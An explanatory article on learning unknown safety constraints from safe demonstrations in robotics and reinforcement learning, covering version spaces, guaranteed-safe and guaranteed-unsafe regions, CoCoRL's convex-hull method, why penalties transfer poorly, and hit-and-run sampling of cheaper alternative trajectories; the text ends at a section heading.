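# Keeping every constraint that fits safe demonstrations: guaranteed-safe, guaranteed-unsafe and ambiguous regions

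## What does it mean to keep every constraint that fits the demonstrations?

In constraint learning from demonstrations, a branch of robotics and machine learning, a learner observes an agent behaving safely and tries to infer the rules the agent follows. The agent may be a human driver, a person guiding a robot arm, or another program. The rules are hard limits. For example, a car must stay out of an accident scene whatever its destination, and a robot carrying a full cup of coffee must keep the cup upright wherever the trip began. Programming every limit by hand for every task is impractical, and it is often much easier to show the robot a few safe ways of doing the job.

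The older fields of inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning use the same sort of recordings to recover the agent's cost, the quantity it tries to minimize, such as path length or travel time. In constraint learning, the learner usually knows the cost and infers the limits. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, gave a reason not to treat a forbidden zone as just another, very large cost. If a driver swerves, a learner that models forbidden zones as penalties cannot tell whether the swerve avoided a penalty or made for a better route. What it learns on one task then transfers poorly to a task with a different cost.

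A few demonstrations are almost never enough to identify the constraint. The learner can pick the constraint that seems to explain them best, or it can keep every constraint that fits. If it keeps them all, anything that every remaining constraint permits is guaranteed safe, anything that they all forbid is guaranteed unsafe, and the learner has to treat the rest as ambiguous.

Glen Chou and co-workers at the University of Michigan developed the approach of keeping every constraint that fits the demonstrations for robots, in papers from 2018 onward. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) divide current constraint learning into two families. Constrained inverse optimal control uses the fact that the demonstrator was optimizing something. It needs little data, but typically requires knowing the equations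 of motion and the general form of the constraint. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning can handle unknown equations of motion and flexible constraint shapes, but it needs much more data, often including behavior that violates the constraint. Chou's early work belongs to constrained inverse optimal control.

### The set-up

The agent carries out tasks. For each one it looks for a trajectory ξ, a record of states and control actions over time, that costs as little as possible:

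minimize c(ξ), subject to the known limits and with every point of ξ inside S(θ*).

The learner has the cost c and the known limits, which are the dynamics (how the system moves in response to the controls), the range of the controls, and the start and goal of the task. The unknown constraint is the set of safe points, S(θ*), whose complement is the unsafe set U(θ*). This constraint is the same for every task, so the learner can pool demonstrations of different tasks.

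A "point" doesn't have to be a position on a floor. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) also learned limits on how fast a quadrotor drone may rotate and on the pose of a robot arm's hand, where a point is six numbers (three for position, three for orientation).

The constraint class is the set of constraints that the learner allows before it uses any data. The constraint parameter θ is the set of numbers that picks one constraint from this class. If the class is all boxes, for example, θ lists the corners of a box. The star marks the true value of θ, which is not given to the learner.

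A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of an agent that obeyed every constraint, including the unknown one. Some methods assume only this. Others also assume that the demonstration was optimal or nearly optimal. Chou and colleagues, for example, let its cost exceed the optimum by a bounded fraction δ. In both cases, the learner sees no violations and no individual points labeled as unsafe.

### Why many constraints always fit

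A rule that forbids everything except the exact points the agent visited fits any set of safe demonstrations. So does a rule that forbids nothing, if the only evidence is that the demonstrations are safe. Unless the constraint class is very narrow, a huge number of other rules lie between these extremes.

Chou and colleagues counted the possible unsafe sets on a 5×5 grid, where an agent takes the shortest path it can find from a start to a goal around a U-shaped obstacle. Each of the 25 cells may be safe or unsafe, which makes 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, about 33.5 million. One demonstration cuts the number to 262,144, because every cell on its path must be safe. A second leaves 4,096, a third 1,024 and a fourth 256. The remaining 256 sets are the 2⁸ ways to label the eight cells the agent never entered, since safe behavior alone doesn't determine whether those cells are safe.

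The researchers then assumed that the agent had taken the shortest allowed path, so any shorter path must cross an unsafe cell. This reduced the number of possible constraint sets from 256 to 3. The three sets agree that 17 cells are safe and 6 are unsafe, but differ on the last two. At least one of those two must be unsafe, but no task has a shorter path that crosses only one of them, so further demonstrations of this kind cannot reveal which.

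All this assumes that the learner knows the cost. If it does not, the ambiguity gets worse. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of rewards (costs with the sign flipped) and constraints can explain the same demonstrations.

### The version space and its three regions

The idea of keeping every consistent candidate is much older than its use in robotics. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) proposed it for programs that learn rules from examples. The version space is the set of all rules consistent with the training data so far, and each new example eliminates the rules that conflict with it. Mitchell tested the idea on Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. *Generalization as Search* (Mitchell, 1982) described the same process as a search through rules ordered from specific to general.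 With this ordering, the learner can represent the version space by storing only its most specific and most general rules.

Chou and colleagues applied the term to safety, where the candidates are possible unsafe sets and the examples are trajectories. Every point on a safe trajectory is safe, but an unsafe trajectory is only guaranteed to have at least one unsafe point, and the learner may not know which.

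In symbols, the version space F contains every θ in the constraint class that passes two tests:

- every point of every demonstration lies in S(θ);
- every trajectory that the learner has inferred to be unsafe has at least one point in U(θ).

The unsafe trajectories are those that meet all the known constraints and do better on the agent's objective than the demonstration. An optimal agent would have taken one if it had been allowed to. A learner that knows nothing about the agent's objective skips this test.

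The regions follow directly:

- guaranteed-safe region = the intersection of S(θ) over all θ in F;
- guaranteed-unsafe region = the intersection of U(θ) over all θ in F;
- ambiguous region = all other points.

For an ambiguous point, F contains at least one constraint that allows it and at least one that forbids it. The learner therefore cannot prove that the point is safe or that it is unsafe, so a point outside the guaranteed-safe region may still be safe.

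### The central guarantee

Suppose the true parameter θ* is in F. By definition, every θ in F allows every point in the guaranteed-safe region. θ* therefore allows them too, so these points really are safe. Similarly, every θ in F, including θ*, forbids every point in the guaranteed-unsafe region, so those points really are unsafe.

Researchers call a learned region conservative when it lies entirely inside the true region it represents. Both guaranteed regions are conservative whenever θ* is in F. This proof uses no probabilities and requires no minimum sample size, so it holds after a single demonstration.

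Chou and colleagues then show that θ* belongs to F by checking it against the two tests. It passes the test on demonstrations because the agent was safe, and the test on unsafe trajectories because any alternative that does better than an optimal demonstration on the agent's objective must break the rule somewhere.

The guarantee rules out false certificates, but it sets no minimum on coverage, which is how much of the true safe or unsafe set the learned region fills. Even a useless learner that certifies nothing would meet the guarantee.

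Enlarging F can only shrink the guaranteed regions, as Chou and colleagues prove in a lemma, because a point is guaranteed safe or unsafe only if every constraint in F classifies it that way. As long as the constraint class stays fixed, new data can only remove members from F, so a point that was guaranteed safe stays that way. A program that cannot compute F exactly can use any larger set that contains it, and its guarantees will still be correct but may cover less. Similarly, a designer who doesn't know whether an obstacle takes three boxes to describe or five can allow five. This is sound even if three are enough, though the guaranteed regions may be smaller.

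### An unknown speed limit

For example, a road might have an unknown speed limit between 0 and 100 km/h. The constraint class is then "speeds up to θ are allowed", with θ anywhere in that range. Before the learner has seen any drives, every value of θ fits, so F is the whole range and only standing still is guaranteed safe.

The learner now gets recordings of two safe drives, one at 40 and one at 55. Any limit below 55 would have made the faster drive illegal, so F shrinks to the limits from 55 to 100. All of these limits allow every speed up to 55, so the guaranteed-safe region is 0 to 55. The guaranteed-unsafe region is empty because F still includes a limit of 100, which forbids no speed in the range. Given the drive at 55, the drive at 40 adds no information, and neither would any number of additional drives at or below 55.

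Suppose the learner also knows that this driver prefers to go faster, and that no known obstacle, such as traffic or a weak engine, prevented driving at 60 on the second drive. The driver would then have preferred 60 but didn't choose it, so the limit must be below 60. F now holds the limits from 55 up to but not including 60, all of which forbid 60 and above. Only speeds between 55 and 60 are still ambiguous.

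| What the learner has to go on | Version space | Guaranteed safe | Guaranteed unsafe | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drives | limits from 0 to 100 | 0 only | nothing | above 0, up to 100 |
| Safe drives at 40 and 55 | limits from 55 to 100 | 0 to 55 | nothing | above 55, up to 100 |
| The same drives, and 60 passed up | limits from 55 to just under 60 | 0 to 55 | 60 to 100 | between 55 and 60 |
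| The same evidence, but any set of speeds may be off limits | every set that includes 60 and excludes 40 and 55 | 40 and 55 only | 60 only | all other speeds |

The last row shows how much the learner's conclusions depend on the constraint class. The evidence covers only three speeds, and the learner can classify 20 or 90 only because it assumes that the rule is a single upper limit. Chou and colleagues use the same kind of extrapolation to learn constraints with many dimensions, where any set of demonstrations can cover only a small fraction of the space.

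Suppose the driver, who likes speed, went at 40 on the first drive because a slow tractor was in front. If the learner's data include the tractor, this causes no problem. If they don't, the learner should infer, as before, that 55 is not allowed, because the driver could have gone at 55 and did not. But the other recording shows a safe drive at 55, so no limit fits both the inference and the recording, and F is empty.

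### What the proof needs

The guarantees hold only if the class of constraints the learner considers includes the true one. Suppose the road in the example also has a minimum speed of 30 km/h, as some motorways do, and both drives respect it. A learner that considers only upper limits will certify 10 km/h as guaranteed safe. No number of recordings from law-abiding drivers will correct this error, because all of them are consistent with an upper limit alone.

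Chou and colleagues encountered a milder form of this with a U-shaped obstacle that takes three boxes to describe. Their program used as few boxes as the data required. After the second demonstration, two boxes were enough, and the "guaranteed" unsafe region included some safe states. The third demonstration required a third box, which removed the error. They also prove that, in general, the guarantee can fail when the class has too few boxes. The designer has to get a safe upper bound on the number of boxes from a source other than the data, since part of the obstacle may always be somewhere no demonstration has come near.

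The data also have to be correct. If the true limit is 60 and one of the "safe" recordings shows somebody driving at 70, the learner discards the true limit and certifies everything up to 70 as safe. The learner can also be wrong about the driver's options. If the limit is 80 but the driver stayed below 60 because of a worn tire that the learner had no information about, the learner will wrongly declare 60 and above unsafe. In this example, that mistake makes the trip slower but endangers nobody.

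The designer can detect some of these errors. When bad data contradict good data, as with the unexplained drive at 40, F becomes empty, which at least shows that an assumption is false. The textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* warns that version spaces collapse easily in this way, and notes that the method has no bias beyond the choice of the class of hypotheses. The two errors here that put unsafe speeds in the guaranteed-safe region, the minimum speed and the speeder at 70, would not have emptied F.

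### Keeping all of them, or picking one

Most methods in the reinforcement-learning family return a single constraint. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an agent takes high-reward trajectories with exponentially higher probability. They choose the constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely, which in practice is the one that rules out the most probability without ruling out any demonstration. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) expresses the same criterion as minimizing the total weight of all the trajectories still allowed. For the speed limit the answer would be 55, the tightest member of F. That choice is cautious, but the approach does not guarantee caution. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common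 variant that trades likelihood against the size of the constraint set. On the 5×5 grid such a method might well forbid one of the two undecided cells and leave the other open, with no evidence that it is safe. Scobee and Sastry fairly object that Chou's 2018 method leaves the possible constraints unranked unless somebody supplies a ranking, and has no principled way to supply one. A ranking would help a planner that must cross ambiguous ground by indicating which parts are probably safe.

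Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly produces a single answer or a probability. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a system that turns language instructions into robot control, uses nearly the same two consistency tests but solves for one parameter value that passes them. Zhang and colleagues train one neural network to represent the constraint, using the safe demonstrations and simulated behavior that would have earned more reward. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to its estimate at every point. The method requests new demonstrations from start and goal points that the model rates as safe with at least a chosen probability.

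## What do safe demonstrations prove if nothing is known about the demonstrator's aims?

If a learner doesn't know the demonstrator's aims, safe demonstrations prove only that the demonstrated behavior was safe. For example, a recording of a car turning left does not show whether the driver was going home, avoiding traffic or taking the scenic route. The learner cannot infer anything from the roads the driver didn't take, because the driver may not have wanted to take them.

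On the 5×5 grid, safe demonstrations alone left every unvisited cell undecided. More generally, if the safe set can have any shape, only the visited points are guaranteed safe, and no point is guaranteed unsafe.

The learner can certify more if the safe set is known to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but a ring is not. The convex hull of a group of points is the smallest convex set that contains them, and it consists of all their weighted averages. For three points not in a line, it is the triangle with those corners.

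Suppose the safe set can be any convex set. Every convex set that contains the demonstrated points also contains their convex hull, so the whole hull is guaranteed safe. No point outside the hull is guaranteed safe, because the hull is a convex set that fits the data. The guaranteed-unsafe region is empty because the whole space is also convex and fits the data.

All of this depends on the true safe set being convex, and a set of safe positions on a map often isn't. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) identifies a setting where the definition of safety makes the safe set convex. Its method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), learns which ways of behaving are safe rather than which places are.

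### Turning a policy into a point

CoCoRL works with constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs), in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions, and chance may affect where an action leads. The agent follows a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Every step earns some reward and also adds to one or more totals that the agent must keep low, such as time spent speeding. Researchers call these quantities "costs", but "hazard scores" is less confusing because the cost that a demonstrator minimizes is something different.

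A policy is safe if, for every hazard score h_j,

J_j(π) = expected value of Σ γᵗ h_j(s_t, a_t) ≤ ξ_j.

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and ξ_j is the limit. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight.

The learner receives several safe policies and a list of features f(s, a), which are measurements taken at every step. Each demonstrator may have had a different reward in mind, but the same limits applied to all of them. The learner isn't given the rewards, the hazard scores, the limits or the number of limits. The method assumes that each hazard score is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights φ_j. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) made the same assumption about rewards.

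The feature expectations of a policy, f(π), are the average discounted totals of the features when an agent follows it. Because hazard scores are weighted sums of features, J_j(π) = φ_j · f(π). A policy's safety therefore depends only on f(π), a point with one coordinate per feature. Each limit confines the safe points to one side of a flat boundary, so the safe region is convex.

Lindner and colleagues used a driving simulator in which the safety-relevant features were speeding, driving too close to another car, colliding and leaving the road. They describe the limits as shares of time, with a safe driver allowed to speed in up to 20% of steps and collide in up to 5%.

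Learning constraints without knowing the rewards was new. Earlier methods such as Scobee and Sastry's require the rewards, and some recent work still does. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, for example, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) learn from safe trajectories with observable rewards.

### Why a mixture of safe policies is safe

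Take two safe policies, π₁ and π₂. Before each run, the agent picks π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, then follows its pick to the end. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) describes this way of running a mixture and notes that its expected totals are the weighted averages of the originals. For every hazard score,

J_j(mixture) = λ J_j(π₁) + (1 − λ) J_j(π₂) ≤ λ ξ_j + (1 − λ) ξ_j = ξ_j.

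The mixture therefore stays within every limit. The agent doesn't need to make a random choice at the start, because a single policy can reproduce the mixture's average frequencies of states and actions (*Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains*, 2022).

The same calculation works for any number of demonstrators and any weights, so every policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull of the demonstrators' is safe. This is CoCoRL's safety theorem, and it doesn't require the demonstrators to have been good at their tasks. A driver who went slowly and took detours is as useful as a skilled one, provided both stayed within the limits.

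The proof also does not use the dynamics. So if the roads or the other drivers change, a policy whose feature expectations in the new environment fall inside the old hull is still safe, as long as the discount factor, the limits and the way features determine hazard stay the same. Copying an old policy does not guarantee safety, because the same driving style may produce more near misses among more aggressive drivers.

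### A worked example

Suppose there are two features, speeding and tailgating, and three safe demonstrators. A never speeds but tailgates a lot, with feature expectations (0, 4). B does the reverse, with (4, 0), and C does a little of each, with (1, 1).

Is a policy at (2, 1) safe? Giving A weight 1/8, B weight 3/8 and C weight 1/2 yields

1/8 · (0, 4) + 3/8 · (4, 0) + 1/2 · (1, 1) = (2, 1).

The weights are positive and sum to 1, so (2, 1) is in the hull and guaranteed safe, even though no demonstrator behaved this way and the learner still does not know the limits.

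To plan with the hull, the learner has to turn it into constraints. Lindner and colleagues use a standard program called Quickhull to find its flat faces, each of which becomes one linear inequality. With x for speeding and y for tailgating, the triangle has three:

- x + y ≤ 4
- 3x + y ≥ 4
- x + 3y ≥ 4

These inequalities define a new CMDP, and any solver for constrained problems can look for the best policy under the new task's reward. Finding a policy that satisfies known constraints is an established problem. For example, *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) searches for a mixed policy whose long-term measurements fall inside a convex target set specified in advance, whereas CoCoRL gets the set from demonstrations.

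The hull may have more or fewer faces than there are true limits, and the faces may make little sense as rules. Two of the three inequalities here set minimums, so a planner that stays inside the triangle has to speed or tailgate at least a little. A policy at (0.5, 0.5) does less of both than C but lies outside the hull.

Most people would accept (0.5, 0.5) because they know that less speeding and less tailgating cannot make driving more dangerous. The learner lacks this information, so it can't rule out that one of the features measures something protective, like checking the mirrors, and that the true limit is a minimum. If a designer adds the assumption that less of either feature is never less safe, the guaranteed-safe region grows to include every point with x + y ≤ 4 and no negative coordinates. C's demonstration then adds nothing, because A's and B's alone would certify the same region.

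With one demonstration the hull is a single point, and with two it is a segment, and a planner can hardly hit either exactly. Lindner and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance around flat hulls, although their theorem doesn't cover policies in that margin. They also leave out demonstrations that would barely enlarge the hull. This can't harm safety, because removing points can only shrink the hull.

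### Why no larger set is guaranteed safe

Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a learner cannot certify any policy outside the hull as safe. For any such policy, they describe a world in which every demonstrator was optimal and that policy is unsafe. The true constraints in this world are exactly the faces of the hull, so all the demonstrators obey them and the policy breaks at least one. The demonstrators' rewards can be zero everywhere, which makes every safe policy optimal. Nothing in the data rules this world out, so the hull is exactly the guaranteed-safe region.

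The zero rewards also explain why the learner cannot certify anything as unsafe, since the choices of a demonstrator with no preferences would never reveal a constraint. In an appendix, Lindner and colleagues also assume that each demonstrator was optimal for some unknown reward that is a weighted sum of the features, and that no demonstrator was indifferent among all the demonstrated policies.

Under these assumptions, the only weighted sums that make C's policy at least as good as both A's and B's are those in which speeding and tailgating are bad. C would therefore have preferred (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1). If some policy achieves (0.5, 0.5), C must have passed it up because it was unsafe.

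| Feature expectations | Demonstrations are safe | Safe, and less of both is never less safe | Safe, and optimal for unknown linear rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | safe | safe | safe |
| (0.5, 0.5) | ambiguous | safe | unsafe |
| (3, 3) | ambiguous | ambiguous | ambiguous |

The two extra assumptions thus lead to opposite conclusions about the same point. If both are true, no policy can achieve (0.5, 0.5), perhaps because traffic makes some tailgating unavoidable; otherwise, one of them is wrong. A designer should therefore require much more confidence to add an assumption of this kind than to assume only that the demonstrations are safe.

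Optimality also affects how quickly the hull fills out. A hundred drivers with identical habits all produce the same point. If demonstrators are optimal for varied linear rewards, and future tasks come from the same distribution of rewards, the hull eventually contains a best safe policy for essentially every such task. Lindner and colleagues prove that the expected loss of reward from staying in the hull then tends to zero, although their bound on the number of demonstrations needed rises steeply with the number of features. Policies in the hull are safe even if these assumptions fail.

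### Why not infer a penalty instead?

Inverse reinforcement learning seems simpler, but it can fail to keep future policies away from danger. The learner finds a reward that makes the demonstrated behavior optimal, and relies on low rewards to discourage dangerous behavior. Lindner and colleagues prove two propositions about such failures, using the same tiny problem for both.

The problem has one state and two actions, and only the immediate choice counts. The agent may take each action at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to choose each with probability 1/2. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that observes this policy has to assign both actions the same reward, because otherwise always taking the more rewarding action would be better. But with equal rewards, always taking action 1 is also optimal, and that breaks the limit on action 1. So for some CMDPs, every reward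 that could explain the demonstrator's behavior also has unsafe optimal policies.

The other proposition concerns a penalty shared by several demonstrators, and it applies even if the learner knows all their rewards. Suppose one demonstrator gets a reward of 1 from either action, while another gets 0 from action 1 and 1 from action 2. The limits force both to choose evenly between the actions. No single penalty can explain both demonstrators' choices, because the first requires the same penalty for both actions and the second requires a penalty that is larger by 1 for action 2.

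*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible of the rest at a point between them. The agent can meet these requirements by choosing between its two available moves with equal probability at every step. But no fixed weighting of rewards for being in each place guarantees that it will, because every such weighting has a deterministic optimal policy. A deterministic policy always leaves the middle point in the same direction, so it neglects one of the regions.

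There is still a serious case for penalties. The propositions show that some optimal policies are unsafe, but not that all are, and an algorithm that breaks ties at random would get the two-action problem right. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that inferring constraints and inferring penalties are equivalent optimization problems for certain classes of constraint functions. The main condition is that multiplying any function in the class by a positive number gives another function in the class. In the paper's tests on simulated control tasks, the simpler penalty method matched or outperformed earlier constraint-learning methods.

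But their theorem is about explaining a demonstrator on a task with a given reward, and a learned constraint is most useful when the task changes. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two paths. One path earns 2 but crosses an unsafe state, and the other earns 1. A penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe state explains why the demonstrator takes the safe path, because it reduces the unsafe path's value to 0.5. If conditions change so that the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe path earns 0.5, the unsafe path is worth 1 after the penalty, and a planner would take it. A hard ban on the unsafe state would keep the planner on the safe path whatever the two paths earned.

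Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in four gridworlds, where the transferred penalties led to unsafe policies and the transferred constraints did not. The penalty method learned faster, and their bound on the number of samples it needs is smaller by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². They note that when a limit applies only to an average, the hazard score learned by ordinary constraint inference can also fail to guarantee safety in a new environment, although it is more reliable than a penalty.

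CoCoRL avoids the problem because it transfers the limits themselves, which apply no matter how high the reward is. In Lindner and colleagues' own experiments, it stayed safe, while the penalty-based methods often did not. However, a planner may have to reject a safe policy because it lies outside the hull.

### An obstacle between two safe paths

Suppose a robot has to get past a pillar one meter in radius, centered at (0, 0). In one demonstration it passes on the left through (−2, 0), and in another on the right through (2, 0). The midpoint of these two safe positions is the center of the pillar, so a learner that treats the convex hull of the visited positions as safe would certify driving into the pillar.

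The theorem about hulls is still correct, but its assumption of convexity is false, as it often is when there are obstacles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) builds its safe sets from regions to stay inside and regions to avoid, and notes that the resulting sets are naturally non-convex. Operations researchers who take hulls of observed decisions also have to assume that the set of allowed decisions is convex.

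CoCoRL handles the pillar correctly if one of its features is time spent inside the pillar. Both demonstrations score zero on this feature, so every point in their hull does too. The even mixture of the two policies goes left half the time and right half the time, so the robot never enters the pillar, even though its average position may be inside it. A policy that drives straight ahead scores above zero, so it falls outside the hull.

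The same method fails if the features are poorly chosen. If the only feature were the robot's average sideways position, driving straight into the pillar would have the same feature value as the safe mixture, and CoCoRL would certify it as safe. The assumption that hazard is a weighted sum of the features would be false, because no weighted sum of average positions can measure time spent in the pillar.

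In a problem with finitely many states and actions, a designer can always satisfy that assumption by using one feature per state-action pair, which records how often the agent takes that action in that state. But if no demonstrator used a pair, its feature is zero throughout the hull, so any policy that uses the pair even occasionally is uncertified. The learner can still combine the demonstrated behaviors in new proportions, but this is close to the weakest case, where only visited points are guaranteed safe.

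A shorter list of features lets the learner generalize further, but a list that is too short makes the guarantee false. Lindner and colleagues faced this choice when they tested, in a driving simulator, whether a learner that had seen only left and right turns could safely go straight. They gave it just the four features relevant to safety and left out the simulator's feature for reaching the goal by going straight. Every demonstration would have scored zero on that feature, so including it would have made the hull exclude all successful trips straight ahead. Leaving it out amounted to assuming that going straight is not dangerous in itself.

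A similar idea for language models uses features learned in training. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes safety limits that are flat boundaries in a model's internal feature space, and explicitly compares them to limits on feature expectations. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) builds on this and finds that the learned boundaries converge to two planes. Finding these boundaries requires both safe and unsafe examples, because they separate safe representations from unsafe ones. They also lack the guarantee that a hull of safe points has.

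### Safe on average

CoCoRL's limits apply to expected totals, which don't bound what happens in a single run. Suppose drivers may speed for an average of two minutes per trip. A driver who speeds for twenty minutes on one trip in ten and never on the others is within the limit. Discounting further loosens the limits on later violations. With γ = 0.9, the value in Lindner and colleagues' gridworlds, a violation 22 steps into a run counts about a tenth as much as one at the start.

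Researchers often call limits of this kind soft constraints. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes them as constraints that an agent satisfies on average per episode, and contrasts them with the hard constraints of earlier work. Soft constraints suit quantities like fuel use or wear, but for collisions with pedestrians, a designer would want a limit of zero. If hazard scores cannot be negative, an average of zero means the total is zero in practically every run, so a zero limit works as a hard constraint.

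Matching the demonstrators' averages does not guarantee safety when the true rule limits each run to some amount above zero. Suppose no trip may include more than two minutes of speeding, and all the demonstrators obey this. A mixture that picks one demonstrator's policy for each trip obeys it too, because each trip is one that some demonstrator might have made. But a planner that works inside the hull of feature expectations may return a different policy with the same averages, such as that of the driver who breaks the limit by speeding for twenty minutes on one trip in ten. Researchers who need a limit to hold at every moment have to build that into the problem, as *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) does for non-convex feature spaces.

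The theorem requires each demonstrator's exact feature expectations, but a learner usually has to estimate them from a limited number of recorded runs. For estimates, Lindner and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that, with high probability, policies in the estimated hull exceed the limits by no more than a chosen ε. Halving ε takes four times as many runs. Their formula for the number of runs omits a square from the standard inequality it relies on, and can give too low a number when γ is close to 1.

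They also describe a stricter option, in which the learner draws a region of uncertainty around each estimate, considers every hull that the true points could form, and certifies only what lies in all of these hulls. If the regions are large, it may certify nothing.

### One unsafe demonstration

Lindner and colleagues list the assumption that all demonstrations are safe as one of the main limitations of CoCoRL. In the earlier example, suppose the true limit is x + y ≤ 4 and someone mistakenly adds a reckless driver at (8, 8) to the data. The hull now stretches from the original triangle out to (8, 8) and includes (5, 5), where x + y is 10, two and a half times the limit.

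The damage is limited, because each total in the hull is a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals, so no certified policy can exceed a limit by more than the worst demonstrator did. Policies near the original triangle give the reckless driver little weight and exceed the limit only slightly, if at all. But a planner optimizing for high reward may well choose a policy near the reckless driver's corner if speeding shortens the trip.

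CoCoRL's method of choosing points makes matters worse. It starts with a random demonstration and repeatedly adds the one farthest from the current hull. This covers a set of safe demonstrations efficiently, but it is also likely to add an extreme outlier early.

The learner also cannot detect this mistake from the data. In the speed-limit example, bad data could empty the version space, which would show that an assumption was false. Here the version space cannot become empty, because some convex set always contains all the demonstrations, however reckless one of them was. A learner that relies on safety alone has no evidence that anything is forbidden, so no demonstration can contradict what it has learned.

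## How can a cheaper path not taken show that something is forbidden?

If a learner is given the quantity a demonstrator was trying to minimize, it can treat a path that would have made that quantity smaller, but wasn't taken, as evidence that something on that path is forbidden. Suppose a courier always takes the shortest allowed route, and walks 12 meters around the edge of a courtyard instead of 8 meters across it. Something on the direct line must be forbidden.

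If a trajectory meets all the known constraints and has a lower cost than the demonstration, an optimal demonstrator would have taken it unless the unknown constraint forbade it. Every such trajectory must therefore break the unknown constraint somewhere, so the learner can label it unsafe even though nobody carried it out. Chou and colleagues built their 2018 method on this inference.

A small example can be solved by hand. A robot goes from (0, 0) to (2, 0) in two steps of at most 2 meters each, and only the places where it stops have to be safe. The cost is the sum of the squared step lengths. In the demonstration the robot stops at (1, 1) on the way, which costs 2 + 2 = 4. Stopping at (x, y) instead would cost

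2(x − 1)² + 2y² + 2,

which is less than 4 whenever (x, y) is less than 1 meter from (1, 0). Every point in that disc would have been a cheaper place to stop, so every point in it is unsafe. One demonstration has certified about 3 square meters as forbidden, and the robot never stopped inside the disc.

### What the learner has to know

The learner needs to use the same objective as the demonstrator. A driver who takes a 20 km motorway instead of a 12 km road through villages may just want to save time. If the learner's objective is to minimize distance, it will infer that the village road is closed.

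The demonstration also has to be a global optimum, meaning that no allowed trajectory has a lower cost. Suppose the road around the north of a lake is 12 km long, the road around the south is 10 km, and both are open. The northern route is locally optimal because no small change would shorten it, so a driver or a planning program might well settle for it. The learner would then wrongly infer that the southern road is forbidden. If the demonstration's cost is known to be at most a fraction δ above the lowest possible cost, the learner can still use alternatives that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ.

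The learner must also know which alternatives were physically possible. The 2018 method used the equations of motion to determine this, but Chou and colleagues pointed out a year later that a simulator is enough. The learner runs a sequence of controls through the simulator and checks whether the resulting trajectory reaches the goal at a lower cost.

An alternative that costs exactly as much as the demonstration proves nothing, because an optimal demonstrator could have picked either.

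### Finding cheaper alternatives by hit-and-run sampling

On a small grid, a program can list every cheaper path. In a continuous space there are usually infinitely many, and finding even one is a planning problem. Chou and colleagues call this the hardest part of the method.

They use a technique called hit-and-run sampling, which treats a whole trajectory as one point in a space with many dimensions. A recording of 50 steps, with four numbers for the state and two for the controls at each step, becomes a point with 300 coordinates. The cheaper alternatives form a region in this space, and the demonstration lies on its edge. The sampler works as follows:

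1. Start at the demonstration.
2. Pick a random direction.
3. Find the part of the line in that direction that lies inside the region.
4. Jump to a random point on that part, record it as an unsafe trajectory, and go back to step 2.

In the two-step example, the region is the disc around (1, 0), and the demonstration is at the top, (1, 1). If the sampler picks the direction straight down, the line runs through the disc to (1, −1), and the sampler might land on (1, 0.3). After enough jumps, the samples are spread evenly over the region.

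Step 3 depends on the problem. It is easiest when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, as is common in control engineering. The region is then an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. If the current trajectory is ξ, the direction is r and the cost is ξᵀVξ for a matrix V of cost weights, the ends of the line segment are the two values of β that solve

(ξ + βr)ᵀ V (ξ + βr) = cost of the demonstration.

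To make sure that samples satisfy the dynamics, the program keeps each sample's starting state and controls and recalculates every later state from them. It throws away samples whose controls exceed the limits. It also adds a large penalty for missing the goal, so the remaining samples end very close to it.

For other convex costs the quadratic formula doesn't apply, so the program searches for the two ends numerically. If the region isn't convex, the line may leave and re-enter it several times. In that case, the program tries a random β from a range and checks whether the result is a cheaper alternative. If it isn't, the program shrinks the range toward the current trajectory and tries again. The samples still spread out evenly in the long run, but this takes more samples.

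Sampling trajectories can take much longer for some robots than for others. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) reports that, on a 2017 laptop, sampling 300,000 trajectories took 11.5 minutes for a robot that can move in any direction, while sampling 10,000 took two hours for a car with a limited turning rate.

A sampler will always miss some cheaper alternatives, which makes the guaranteed regions smaller but not wrong.

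### From unsafe trajectories to unsafe cells

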